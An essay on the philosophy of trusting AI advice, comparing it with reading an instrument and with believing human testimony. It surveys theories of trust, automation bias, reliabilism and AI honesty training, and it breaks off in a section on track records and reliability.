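# Calibrated reliance on AI: treating its advice as an instrument reading or as the word of a trusted agent

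## Reading an instrument and taking someone's word

Calibrated reliance on AI means acting on an AI system's advice as far as the system's accuracy on the task warrants. People ask these systems about symptoms, contracts and computer code, often because they could not work out the answer themselves. Two older fields are relevant to when people should believe this advice. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked what entitles a person to believe an instrument or another human being. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked why operators follow automated aids that are wrong and ignore aids that are right.

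### A temperature and a diagnosis

A woman feels ill and takes her temperature with a digital thermometer. It shows 39.4 °C, and she concludes that she has a fever. The next day a doctor examines her and tells her that she has a kidney infection, which she also believes.

Her grounds for the first belief are that the manufacturer tested the thermometer against a reference, it has given sensible readings before, and she used it as the leaflet directs. None of these grounds requires the thermometer to know anything. She may have similar grounds for accepting the diagnosis, such as the doctor's medical degree and good record with other patients. But the doctor also *told* her the diagnosis, and so vouched for it. In accepting it, she believes the doctor as well as the diagnosis.

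The difference is clearer when things go wrong. Suppose the thermometer had a failing sensor and the patient's temperature was normal all along. She may be annoyed, but it makes no sense to resent a thermometer. The sensible response to the malfunction is to check the thermometer against another one, then adjust it or throw it away. Now suppose the kidney infection was really appendicitis. Unlike the thermometer, the doctor could be at fault. The doctor may have made a reasonable mistake about ambiguous signs, but may also have skipped part of the examination or said something convenient to clear the waiting room. The doctor is accountable for the diagnosis, so the patient can ask for the reasons behind it. If they are bad, she can blame the doctor and complain, a medical board can withdraw the doctor's license, and a court can award damages. If the doctor lied, she can also reasonably feel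 betrayed.

Real cases are less clear-cut. A hospital can score its doctors by comparing their diagnoses with later laboratory results, which is roughly how a laboratory checks thermometers. And a thermometer's manufacturer is accountable for it. So the contrast is mostly about how a person relates to the source of the information, and one can rely on a human being the way one relies on an instrument.

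### Testimony, informants and sources

Philosophers call the doctor's statement testimony, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* defines as any case of one person telling something to someone else. The main dispute is over what the hearer needs in order to believe it properly. David Hume held that we properly believe what people tell us only because we have seen such reports turn out true. On this view the patient reasons, at least implicitly, that people like this doctor have usually been right about things like this, so the doctor is probably right now. Thomas Reid replied that children believe what others tell them before they have any such experience, and are right to. If belief in testimony came from experience, it would grow with age, but Reid observed that it is strongest in childhood and that experience then restrains it.

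Few philosophers now defend Hume's position in full, but many still want the hearer to have some positive reason for believing the speaker. One argument is that people can lie, while the objects we perceive cannot. Critics answer that fakes can deceive the eye too, and that a testifier could in principle be a reliable robot with no freedom to lie. Jennifer Lackey supports the demand for positive reasons with an example in which an alien drops what looks like a diary in English, describing events on its home planet. She argues that a reader who simply believed the diary would be gullible, having no reason to think that the text really is English or that it isn't ironic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others don't share this intuition. Still, someone who sides with Reid about strangers giving directions might hesitate here, because much of what makes it reasonable to believe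 a stranger seems to depend on the stranger being a fairly ordinary human.

The philosopher Edward Craig draws a related distinction between informants and mere sources of information, and ties the concept of knowledge to informants alone. Miranda Fricker later used the distinction in work on the injustice of giving a speaker too little credit. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) quotes Fricker, for whom informants are "epistemic agents who convey information" and sources of information are states of affairs from which an inquirer may glean it. A thermometer is a mere source, and Petruzella writes that we check whether it is calibrated, not whether it is honest. With an informant, we also ask whether the speaker is sincere and was well placed to know, and we treat a retraction as meaningful.

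The same person can be both a source and an informant. If the doctor looks at a scan and turns pale, the patient learns something from the doctor's face before the doctor says anything. The doctor is then a source, much like the thermometer, and becomes an informant a minute later by saying "I'm afraid it's serious".

### Reliance and trust

The corresponding distinction in the study of action is between trust and the simpler notion of reliance. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on a person, artifact or natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will. For example, a sailor relies on the tide to peak at half past eight. Reliance doesn't require certainty, or even belief. Someone whose only rope is old may rely on it to hold while doubting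 that it will.

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier proposed in 1986 that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. This explains why, in Baier's words, "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them, because it has no goodwill to rely on.

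Richard Holton showed that this account is incomplete, because one can rely on people, and even on their goodwill, without trusting them. A confidence trickster, for example, relies on the victim's goodwill to get money but doesn't trust the victim. Holton suggested that trust involves taking a "participant stance" toward others, which means treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Katherine Hawley objected that this account is still too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives Hawley's example of a partner who comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. The partner may regard her as a fully responsible person and still not trust her to cook, since she never took that on.

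Hawley replaces Baier's goodwill with commitment. On her view, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells another of Hawley's cases. A colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if one day nothing is left over. If instead the two of you have been planning lunches together and the colleague has said what the next one will be, you may reasonably expect an apology. Hawley's account fits the doctor well, because a doctor who privately dislikes a patient has still taken on a commitment to diagnose her carefully, and she can trust the doctor to keep it.

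Hawley's account has counterexamples too. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after a shipwreck, who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats. The rescuers picked up the officers first, and the sailor felt betrayed. Even the shared starting point is open to question. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that practical reasons can lead people to rely on something but not to trust it. The climber with one rope has an excellent reason to rely on it, but that reason doesn't make the rope seem trustworthy.

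Despite these disagreements, Baier, Holton and Hawley all hold that a person who trusts does more than predict. People blur this when they say they trust their thermometer. Paul Faulkner calls that "predictive" trust, meaning reliance together with a belief that things will turn out as expected. He contrasts it with "affective" trust, in which one person expects another to prove dependable *because* they ought to. Only affective trust leaves a person open to betrayal.

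Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Juan Durán's computational reliabilism extends the idea to the outputs of algorithms. For a reliabilist, the difference between reading an instrument and taking someone's word matters little to what the patient should believe. Her belief about her temperature and her belief about her kidneys have the same kind of justification, and the doctor's vouching matters only insofar as it makes the diagnosis more likely to be true. Someone who thinks that a speaker's word is itself a reason to believe will find this account inadequate.

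### What "calibration" means

The word "calibration" turns up in discussions of instruments, of forecasts and of users, and it means something different in each.

Calibrating an instrument means adjusting it against a standard. A technician puts a thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, sees that it shows 0.5 °C, and corrects it.

A forecaster, or any adviser who states a degree of confidence, is calibrated when that confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. If a doctor says "I'm 80% sure" about a hundred diagnoses, about eighty of them should be correct. This is called probability calibration, and an adviser can have it without being able to tell one case from another. If 30% of the patients at a clinic have an infection, a doctor who tells every patient "there is a 30% chance that you have it" is perfectly calibrated, but the estimates don't help tell the sick from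 the healthy.

Calibrated reliance is a property of the user, who relies on a source as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. The source itself need not be calibrated. Someone who knows that a thermometer reads half a degree high, and subtracts half a degree, is relying on it in a calibrated way. A user can also rely poorly on a calibrated source, as when an adviser who says "60% sure" is right exactly 60% of the time but a listener treats every answer as settled.

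The best-known treatment of calibration in users is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review for engineers who design automated systems. It opens with two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. More recent research on AI advice usually uses the terms overreliance, for following advice that one should reject, and underreliance, for rejecting advice that one should follow.

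Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Baier or Hawley would find this definition much too broad, since it requires neither goodwill nor commitment. It is closer to Faulkner's predictive trust. Lee and See treat reliance as a behavior that trust influences but does not determine. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

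Trust that matches capability on average isn't enough, so they add two further measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the machine's performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function and moment rather than to the system as a whole. A patient's trust has low specificity if she is equally confident in her doctor's opinions on kidneys and on rashes when the doctor is excellent with one and mediocre with the other.

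Lee and See also sort the information on which people base their trust in automation into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is the kind of evidence people use when they rely on a thermometer. Lee and See treat purpose as the counterpart of benevolence in a person, and it depends on the designers' intentions. So even in an engineering framework, some of the grounds for relying on a machine are about people's motives.

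Suppose an adviser answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, a user would get 80 right alone, and the user can't tell which five of the adviser's answers are wrong. The user's best policy is to follow the adviser every time. The user will then follow bad advice five times, and a researcher who judges each case by its outcome will record five instances of overreliance. That count alone doesn't show that the user relied too much, because it also matters what the user could have noticed.

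The concept of automation bias includes this, at least partly. Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes two errors that can result. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's worsening breathing because no alarm has sounded. A commission error happens when people follow an aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In Skitka's flight-simulation experiment, participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate, so they had a sure way to catch its mistakes, but many did not use it. Where no such gauge exists, following wrong advice may just be bad luck.

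### A device that answers in sentences

A chatbot is a device, but its output has the form of testimony because it comes in sentences, often in the first person. Petruzella observes that users argue with chatbots, get frustrated when the answers are evasive, and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction rather than just a different output. They treat the chatbot as an informant. The evidence is informal and comes from introspection, everyday observation and the way companies design these products. Petruzella also allows that researchers and some professionals treat the same outputs as data to verify. Even if the description is right about most users, it doesn't settle whether they are entitled to treat chatbots this way.

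A chatbot doesn't fit easily into either familiar model, the instrument or the trusted agent. A thermometer measures one quantity over a stated range, so its maker can test it over that range and publish the error. A chatbot will answer questions about kidneys, tenancy law and Roman coins, and a good record on one subject may be little evidence of its accuracy on another. This is Lee and See's problem of specificity in an extreme form. Users also often have no other source to check the answer against, since they asked because they lacked other information.

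Treating the chatbot like the doctor becomes a problem when the chatbot makes an error. The user can ask for reasons and will get some, perhaps with an apology, but they come from the same software that made the error. Unlike the doctor, the software has no license to lose. Others may be able to hold a company behind it to account, but that company is in a position closer to the thermometer manufacturer's than to the doctor's.

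Suppose the woman with the fever types her symptoms into a chatbot and reads that she probably has a kidney infection. A record of accuracy could entitle her to believe it, but somebody needs to have measured that accuracy on cases reasonably like hers. If she is instead taking someone's word, it has to be clear whose word it is, and philosophers disagree about whether it could be the chatbot's.

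## Whether an AI can be trusted as a testifier

Many philosophers think that the woman with the fever can't be taking the chatbot's word, because a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Their main argument has three steps:

1. Trusting someone means relying on them and also expecting something further of them, such as goodwill, a commitment or responsibility for what they do.
2. AI systems have no goodwill, take on no commitments and bear no responsibility.
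3. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them.

If taking someone's word requires trusting them, then nobody can properly take an AI system's word either.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar version of the argument in order to resist its conclusion. The paper points out that, if the argument is right, asking whether an AI system is trustworthy is a mistake, like asking what color a number is, so AI systems aren't untrustworthy in the way a swindler is. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, accepted this consequence and called the "trustworthy AI" in the group's own guidelines "conceptual nonsense".

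### Goodwill and blame

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) criticizes the same guidelines and sorts theories of trust into three groups. Rational accounts equate trust with prediction, affective accounts such as Baier's add goodwill, and normative accounts add the expectation that people will do what they ought to. All three require that the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent and is vulnerable if it fails. Ryan grants that these conditions can be met with AI, for example by a passenger in a self-driving car. But affective and normative accounts also require the trusted party to have a particular motive, and they imply that its failure can amount to betrayal. Ryan argues that AI meets neither condition.

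Ryan borrows an example to show why motive matters. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know this can rely on him to behave, but they don't trust him. A rational account of trust would have to count this as trust, so Ryan concludes that such an account describes reliance instead.

Affective trust requires the trusted party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and Ryan argues that nothing matters to an AI system in this way. Normative trust requires that it be appropriate to blame the trusted party. Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when his wife needs to get to the hospital. He feels let down by the robot but concedes that accusing it of betrayal would be unfair, because its software left it no alternative.

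Ryan limits the argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and describes such systems as acting on criteria that their designers put in. That description fits chatbots poorly, because their developers train them on examples and can't list the rules they follow. Ryan therefore needs a separate argument that chatbots have no feelings, one that doesn't assume they only do what their designers wrote, although this doesn't show that a chatbot cares about anyone. The rejection of rational accounts is also open to dispute. Lee and See, for example, could say that the women do trust their employer to behave. Zanotti and colleagues observe that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so it is hard to settle the matter by example.

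### An informant who believes what she says

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, makes a narrower argument about AI as a source of information. It doesn't require choosing between Baier and Hawley, because it uses one condition that Pritchard thinks both should accept: trustworthy informants believe the information they present. Liars fail this condition, even those who have the facts wrong and so tell the truth by accident.

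Pritchard supports the condition with a case from Jennifer Lackey, who uses it for a different purpose. A science teacher who is secretly a creationist teaches evolution well because that is her job, though she doesn't believe it. Pritchard holds that her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches them. But Pritchard expects that a pupil who gave up the creationism of a religious upbringing because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning what she believes, and concludes that the teacher isn't trustworthy.

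Pritchard argues that generative AI is even further from being trustworthy than the teacher, who could present what she believes but doesn't. On this view, a generative model imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, so, like a thermometer and unlike a liar, it can neither believe nor disbelieve its output. People who treat it as an informant have fallen for the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, in which humanlike output leads people to assume humanlike thought.

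The teacher doesn't obviously betray anyone, since she committed to teaching the accepted biology accurately and did so. Pritchard thinks Hawley's account would also require an informant to believe what she asserts, but allows that one might not treat what a teacher says in her professional role as an expression of belief. If so, she taught biology as her pupils trusted her to.

The pupils are entitled to believe the teacher's lessons even though she doesn't believe them herself, so the belief condition settles little for the woman with the fever. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, notes that Lackey requires a speaker's testimony to be reliable but doesn't require the speaker to know that it is true. So even if Pritchard is right that no one can properly trust a chatbot as an informant, a user might still be entitled to believe its answers. Pritchard denies this too, but for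 a different reason, which is that a generative model's correct answers could too easily have been wrong.

The teacher does have one advantage over the chatbot, because she passes on what biologists have checked and believe. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote Elizabeth Fricker making a similar point about automated airport announcements. A traveler who learns that the voice is artificial still has good reason to believe the departure time, because the announcement relays something that people know. A chatbot that reproduces a passage from a medical handbook does much the same. But when it composes a diagnosis for a particular patient, there may be nobody who already knows it is correct.

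### Responsibility in science

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) bases its argument on responsibility rather than belief. Research teams often produce results that no single member can check. Many philosophers, following John Hardwig, conclude that scientists have to trust one another, in the full sense that includes the possibility of betrayal. A scientist who can't redo a colleague's analysis trusts the colleague not to have been fraudulent or careless. Peer review and good record-keeping reduce the need for this trust but can't remove it, because someone has to trust the reviewers and record-keepers.

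Trust in an ordinary instrument rests on trust in the people who understand it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a scientist who doesn't understand a microscope trusts the people who built it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems can't be trusted in this way because they are opaque even to their developers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "essentially" opaque to people if, given their nature, they can't know everything about it that matters to the result. When a system is opaque in this way, no one understands it well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it.

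Koskinen illustrates the problem with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small colored patch that anyone can print. When the patch appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the scene a toaster, whatever else is there. Koskinen reports that it isn't entirely clear why. The classifiers' developers could test for such weaknesses, but they didn't understand the system well enough to rule them out.

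One solution would be to treat a scientist and an AI system as a single "extended" agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Pritchard allow for such agents if the human can monitor how the instrument works, but opaque AI systems can't be monitored this way. Andy Clark drops this requirement, but Koskinen thinks an extended agent without it no longer fits the idea that science depends on trust between responsible people. She concludes that philosophers can't yet reconcile the use of AI in science with their account of trust, but not that scientists should stop using it.

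Koskinen may be asking too much of the people who answer for an instrument. Koskinen notes that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent to them, and that scientific communities cope by documenting and criticizing one another's work. If a radiologist can answer for a judgment without being able to trace every step behind it, a team might be able to answer for an AI system it has tested thoroughly. A reliabilist would go further and say that scientists don't need to trust anyone in this sense, as long as the system gives accurate results.

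### Which arguments depend on machine minds

Pritchard's argument depends on the contested claim that today's AI systems understand nothing and so believe nothing. Pritchard reports a general consensus that generative AI lacks genuine understanding, but acknowledges some dissent. The works cited for the claim are from 2019, 2023 and 2025, so they predate the newest models in use when the paper appeared in August 2026. The inference from imitation to lack of understanding is also disputable, because learning to do something by imitation doesn't rule out coming to understand it.

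*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis (Bell, 2026), presumes that current AI systems have no mental states but lists dissenters. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, for example, are optimistic that current systems have them. Functionalists, who identify mental states by the role they play rather than by what they are made of, can also allow for minds in machines. Ryan's argument about goodwill depends instead on the claim that AI systems have no feelings, and a system could in principle have beliefs without feelings.

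The arguments from responsibility depend less on whether chatbots have beliefs. A four-year-old has beliefs and understands much of what she says, but adults don't hold her fully accountable for it. A company is accountable for its statements whether or not it literally believes anything. So proof that chatbots have beliefs would defeat Pritchard's argument against trusting them as informants, but would leave Koskinen's argument and the normative half of Ryan's mostly intact. Answering those would require showing that it makes sense to hold the chatbot itself responsible.

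### Neither instrument nor testifier

Some philosophers respond by proposing new categories. In 2020 Freiman and Miller proposed that machines give "quasi-testimony", which resembles human testimony but differs in four ways. They wrote that machines don't assert things playfully or imaginatively, can't easily switch to contexts for which nobody programmed them, make different kinds of errors from humans, and have no moral worth. The first two differences no longer hold for chatbots, which write jokes and fiction and move between subjects within one conversation.

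Ori Freiman later argued that beliefs acquired from chatbots are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. Theories of instruments deal with pointers and dials, and don't cover output that states something in a sentence. Theories of testimony usually require a speaker with intentions or responsibility. Freiman therefore proposed a third category, "technology-based" belief, for beliefs people get from nonhuman sources that use natural language. Iizuka objects that this is only a rough sketch. It doesn't explain when such beliefs are justified, which is what someone asking whether to believe a chatbot wants to know.

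Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the hearer uses a source's output. People who believe exactly what the source states regard it as a testifier, while those who infer something else from the output regard it as an instrument. People can regard a human source as an instrument too. According to a famous anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares before the 1929 crash because a shoeshine boy had told him to buy, which he took as a sign that the market was about to fall.

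Iizuka's main example with chatbots is translation. ChatGPT often rendered the English word "reliabilism" with a Japanese word other than the standard one. A philosopher who knows this can replace the wrong word and get a good translation. For this purpose, a source needs to be stable but not accurate, like the thermometer that always reads half a degree high. It would be rude to probe a person repeatedly for such quirks, but people can do this with a chatbot and share what they find with other users.

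When users do take a chatbot at face value, Iizuka suggests they may be able to filter its answers. Suppose its answers are true with probability *a*, and a user can correctly judge whether an answer is true with probability *b*. The user believes the answers that seem true and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the share of the resulting beliefs that are true is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user 90% of the time, about 93% of the beliefs will be true.

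This works only for users who can judge the answers. If the user's judgment is no better than a coin toss, *b* is 50% and the share of true beliefs stays at 60%. The woman with the fever may be close to this, since she didn't know the answer when she asked. Iizuka is also cautious about the filter, because people learned to spot falsehood by listening to other people, and nobody knows whether the same signs work for AI.

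Bell would keep the existing concepts and treat AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, as scientists use a model without believing that it matches its subject in every respect. For example, a user whose two chatbots disagree has much the same problem as a patient whose two doctors disagree, so Bell would apply philosophers' work on the patient's problem to the user's. This is sound only where the two cases are alike in the respects that matter. It may work for comparing track records, but it can't show that a chatbot is accountable, because that is one of the ways chatbots differ from human testifiers.

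### Redefining trust in AI

Zanotti and colleagues argue for a separate notion of trust that applies only to AI. Its purpose, they say, should be to cover what people want from an AI system besides accuracy, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. They point to skin-cancer detectors that perform well in tests but worse on dark skin. In their view, trust in AI, like trust in people, requires reliability and something beyond it, and matters when the person who trusts is vulnerable.

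Zanotti and colleagues' skin-cancer example doesn't fully support their view, because a detector that does worse on dark skin is less reliable for some patients. Transparency and oversight are better examples of something beyond reliability, but the comparison with people is strained here too. Zanotti and colleagues describe climbing a rickety ladder while a coworker, Jessie, holds it. Jessie's moral obligation not to let go gives the climber a kind of guarantee. With AI, the guarantee comes from the people who build fairness into the system and oversee its use, since the system itself has no obligation.

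For Ferrario, trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees, and the less someone monitors a source while relying on it, the more they trust it. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but he trusts it less. Trust also rises with the gain a person expects from relying on the source, which depends on how confident they are in it. So Bob's trust could grow even if his hospital required him to keep making the same checks.

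Baier had earlier written that trust involves "economizing on monitoring", but she also required goodwill. Ferrario doesn't, so on Ferrario's account a woman who never checks her thermometer trusts it a great deal. The account's main advantage is that researchers can measure monitoring without first agreeing on what trust is, although Ferrario notes that nobody has yet tested it systematically. Low monitoring isn't good in itself, since a doctor may stop checking because she is exhausted, so Ferrario adds that reliance should result from a correct assessment of what the system can do. This gives the woman with the fever a sensible standard for how closely to check the chatbot, but it doesn't allow her to take its word the way she takes her doctor's.

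### Whether a company can answer for its chatbot

If a chatbot can't be accountable, perhaps its maker can be. Ryan holds that trust belongs with the maker, using the auction site eBay as an example. Users rely on the website and its algorithms to work, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. Andreas Matthias has argued that no one can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because no one has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies shouldn't escape responsibility just because their products behave in ways they didn't design, and that it would be good if this made them slower to release products. Ryan also worries that calling the AI itself trustworthy would help companies avoid blame.

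Ryan's reply is convincing about who should pay for the harm, but it doesn't show that the company vouches for each answer. The doctor examined the woman before telling her what was wrong, whereas nobody at the chatbot company has considered her symptoms or even knows that she asked. At most, the company can vouch for the system, for instance by stating how often it was right in tests on similar cases. If she trusts the company about that, she is relying on its word for the system's track record and then drawing her own conclusion from the chatbot's output, as she did with the thermometer and its manufacturer. Koskinen's objection also has less force here, because a company can answer for how it tested a system without knowing how the system reached a given answer.

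A deployer (an organization that puts the system to use) can come closer. Suppose a clinic has a doctor read the chatbot's answer, compare it with the results of an examination and sign it. The doctor has then vouched for this diagnosis, and the patient is taking the doctor's word rather than the chatbot's. If the doctor signs without checking the answer, the patient has someone to blame but no better reason to believe the diagnosis.

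Even so, the prospect of blame can be a reason to rely on a source. Pritchard describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows this has good reason to rely on the adviser without trusting him. Similarly, users have reason to rely on a company that faces legal penalties for its chatbot's errors, insofar as the penalties make the company more careful.

### Training a model to be honest

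Developers can also try to make the model itself honest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this includes white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, and express as much confidence as it has. These norms don't apply to "performative" assertions, such as those in a persuasive essay or role-play that a user requests. Honesty is meant to work almost like one of the document's absolute rules, though it isn't formally one.

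Since Hawley ties trust to commitment, it matters whether Claude's constitution creates one. Anthropic has arguably made a commitment by publishing it. If the company secretly trained Claude to mislead people, users could reasonably feel betrayed and not just disappointed. But the commitment is limited, and it doesn't promise a user that a particular answer is honest. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior may not match the constitution, promise to be open about the gaps, and expect to revise the text. Anthropic also writes that it doesn't intend the constitution to be a "rigid legal document".

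It is harder to say that Claude has made a commitment. If the training works, it gives the model a tendency to be honest, which isn't the same as a commitment. Hawley's colleague who always brings too much lunch has a dependable habit but no obligation to share the leftovers. Coming from training doesn't disqualify a commitment, since people also acquire their honesty through upbringing and their commitments are still their own. Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will understand the reasons for its norms and ideally agree with them, and they list several Claude models among the document's authors. But others can also hold a party to the commitments it makes, and if Claude misleads a user, Anthropic rather than Claude has to explain what happened and change the training.

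The instruction to assert only what it believes also presupposes that Claude has beliefs, which Pritchard denies. If Pritchard is right, the model can't follow the instruction literally, but the training could still improve its output. Researchers can test whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its answers shift to please the person asking. Good results would give users the same kind of reason to rely on the model that they have to rely on a well-tested thermometer. Honesty training might make a chatbot less likely to tell the woman with the fever what she hopes to hear, but an honest answer about her kidneys can still be wrong.

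## The reliabilist case for treating AI as an instrument

People who want to treat AI as an instrument can grant that chatbots have no goodwill, commitments or beliefs. If reliabilists are right, a chatbot that is reliable enough about kidneys can still justify the feverish woman's belief about her kidneys, much as her thermometer justifies her belief about her temperature.

### Reliable sources

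Goldman set out process reliabilism in 1979. On his account, perception and memory usually justify beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't, because perception and memory are more reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, quote Goldman's definition of reliability as a tendency "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. A toddler who sees a dog is justified in believing there is a dog, although she knows nothing about how reliable her eyesight is.

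Ernest Sosa compared knowledge from instruments with knowledge from testimony and held that both depend on a reliable source. This would explain why a creationist teacher's pupils can believe her lessons on evolution, since she reliably passes on accepted biology.

Reliabilists disagree about how far to take the comparison. They traditionally counted only what happens inside the believer as part of the belief-forming process, and treated speakers and devices as background conditions. Sanford Goldberg extended the process to include the speaker. If you believe a friend's report of an accident, the reliability of the process behind your belief then depends partly on how good your friend's eyesight and memory are. But Goldberg refused to extend the process to devices. Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, extends it to devices that process information. On Michaelian's account, the user contributes by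 choosing a source and deciding whether to accept what it delivers. So the process behind the woman's belief would include the chatbot's computation, her decision to ask it and any check she makes on the answer.

### Justification without opening the algorithm

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning. Its main rival is justification by transparency. As Durán defines that view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output when two conditions hold:

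1. Someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output.
2. The person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path.

For example, if an algorithm predicts that a patient has the flu, a program called LIME can fit a simpler model to the algorithm's behavior on similar cases. The simpler model may show that sneezing and a headache counted toward the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, object that a program like LIME could itself be biased or leave something out. A second program could explain LIME, but the same doubt would apply to it. At some point people have to accept a program as reliable without an explanation of how it works, so they need some other reason to accept it.

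Durán proposes instead that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, where "true" can mean accurate enough for the purpose at hand. For a system to be reliable, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained its algorithm according to "reliability indicators". These are methods, measurements and practices that contribute to reliability or give evidence of it. None of them requires anyone to trace how the algorithm reached a particular output.

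Schmidt and Blatt think this definition leaves out the user. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. Perhaps only the second person has a reliable way of forming beliefs from the same output. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could be part of a reliable process when a doctor uses it and an unreliable one when a patient does.

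They also point out that no one can work out what to do from a theory of justification alone. If reliability alone justifies a belief, the woman might be justified without being able to tell that she is. To use the chatbot responsibly, she needs some reason to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek had already required such reasons in 2018, so the indicators both help to make a system reliable and give people grounds for thinking it is.

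### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One type, *technical performance*, includes error rates, data handling and tests on unfamiliar cases. The most familiar example is validation. Researchers can validate an algorithm that predicts how a disease will progress by comparing its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, operators couldn't interpret its cryptic error messages, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent disaster when the software failed.

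Indicators of *scientific practice* concern how well the algorithm incorporates what experts already know. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19 by searching a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. This gave researchers some reason to take the suggestion seriously. Durán imagines a second system that picks the same drug from patterns in data, without using any of this biology. Researchers shouldn't take that system's suggestion at face value, but they could accept it after relating it to what they know about the disease and running clinical trials.

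The third type is the *social construction of reliability*. In most of Durán's examples, scientists find and correct errors, though the phrase may suggest that a system becomes reliable because people agree that it is. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defenses against other viruses, such as herpes. BenevolentAI's team accepted the concern about patients with weak immune systems, which narrowed the conditions under which doctors could rely on the result.

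Durán's other example is a neural network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for different patients. It rated asthma patients as low-risk, which was statistically accurate, but their risk was low because they were treated differently from other patients. Physicians tend to assume that such predictions compare patients who get the same care, so a hospital could have read "low risk" as "needs less care" and withdrawn the treatment that was protecting them. Testing the network's accuracy on past patients wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its predictions about them were right.

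Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators against one another, and holds that the weights depend on the system and its purpose. Durán and Pozzi add that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have can count for too much. They call this the "tyranny of the few". For a chatbot, the only indicator a user can find might be a published score on medical exam questions. That score indicates technical performance, but it doesn't show whether doctors have examined the chatbot's advice to real patients.

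### Why a track record isn't enough

Durán holds that reliability is a propensity, meaning that it concerns what a system would do and not just what it has done. This follows William Alston, who says a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". Goldman's word "tendency" could mean either a propensity or a frequency, but Durán takes it to mean the frequency of true beliefs.

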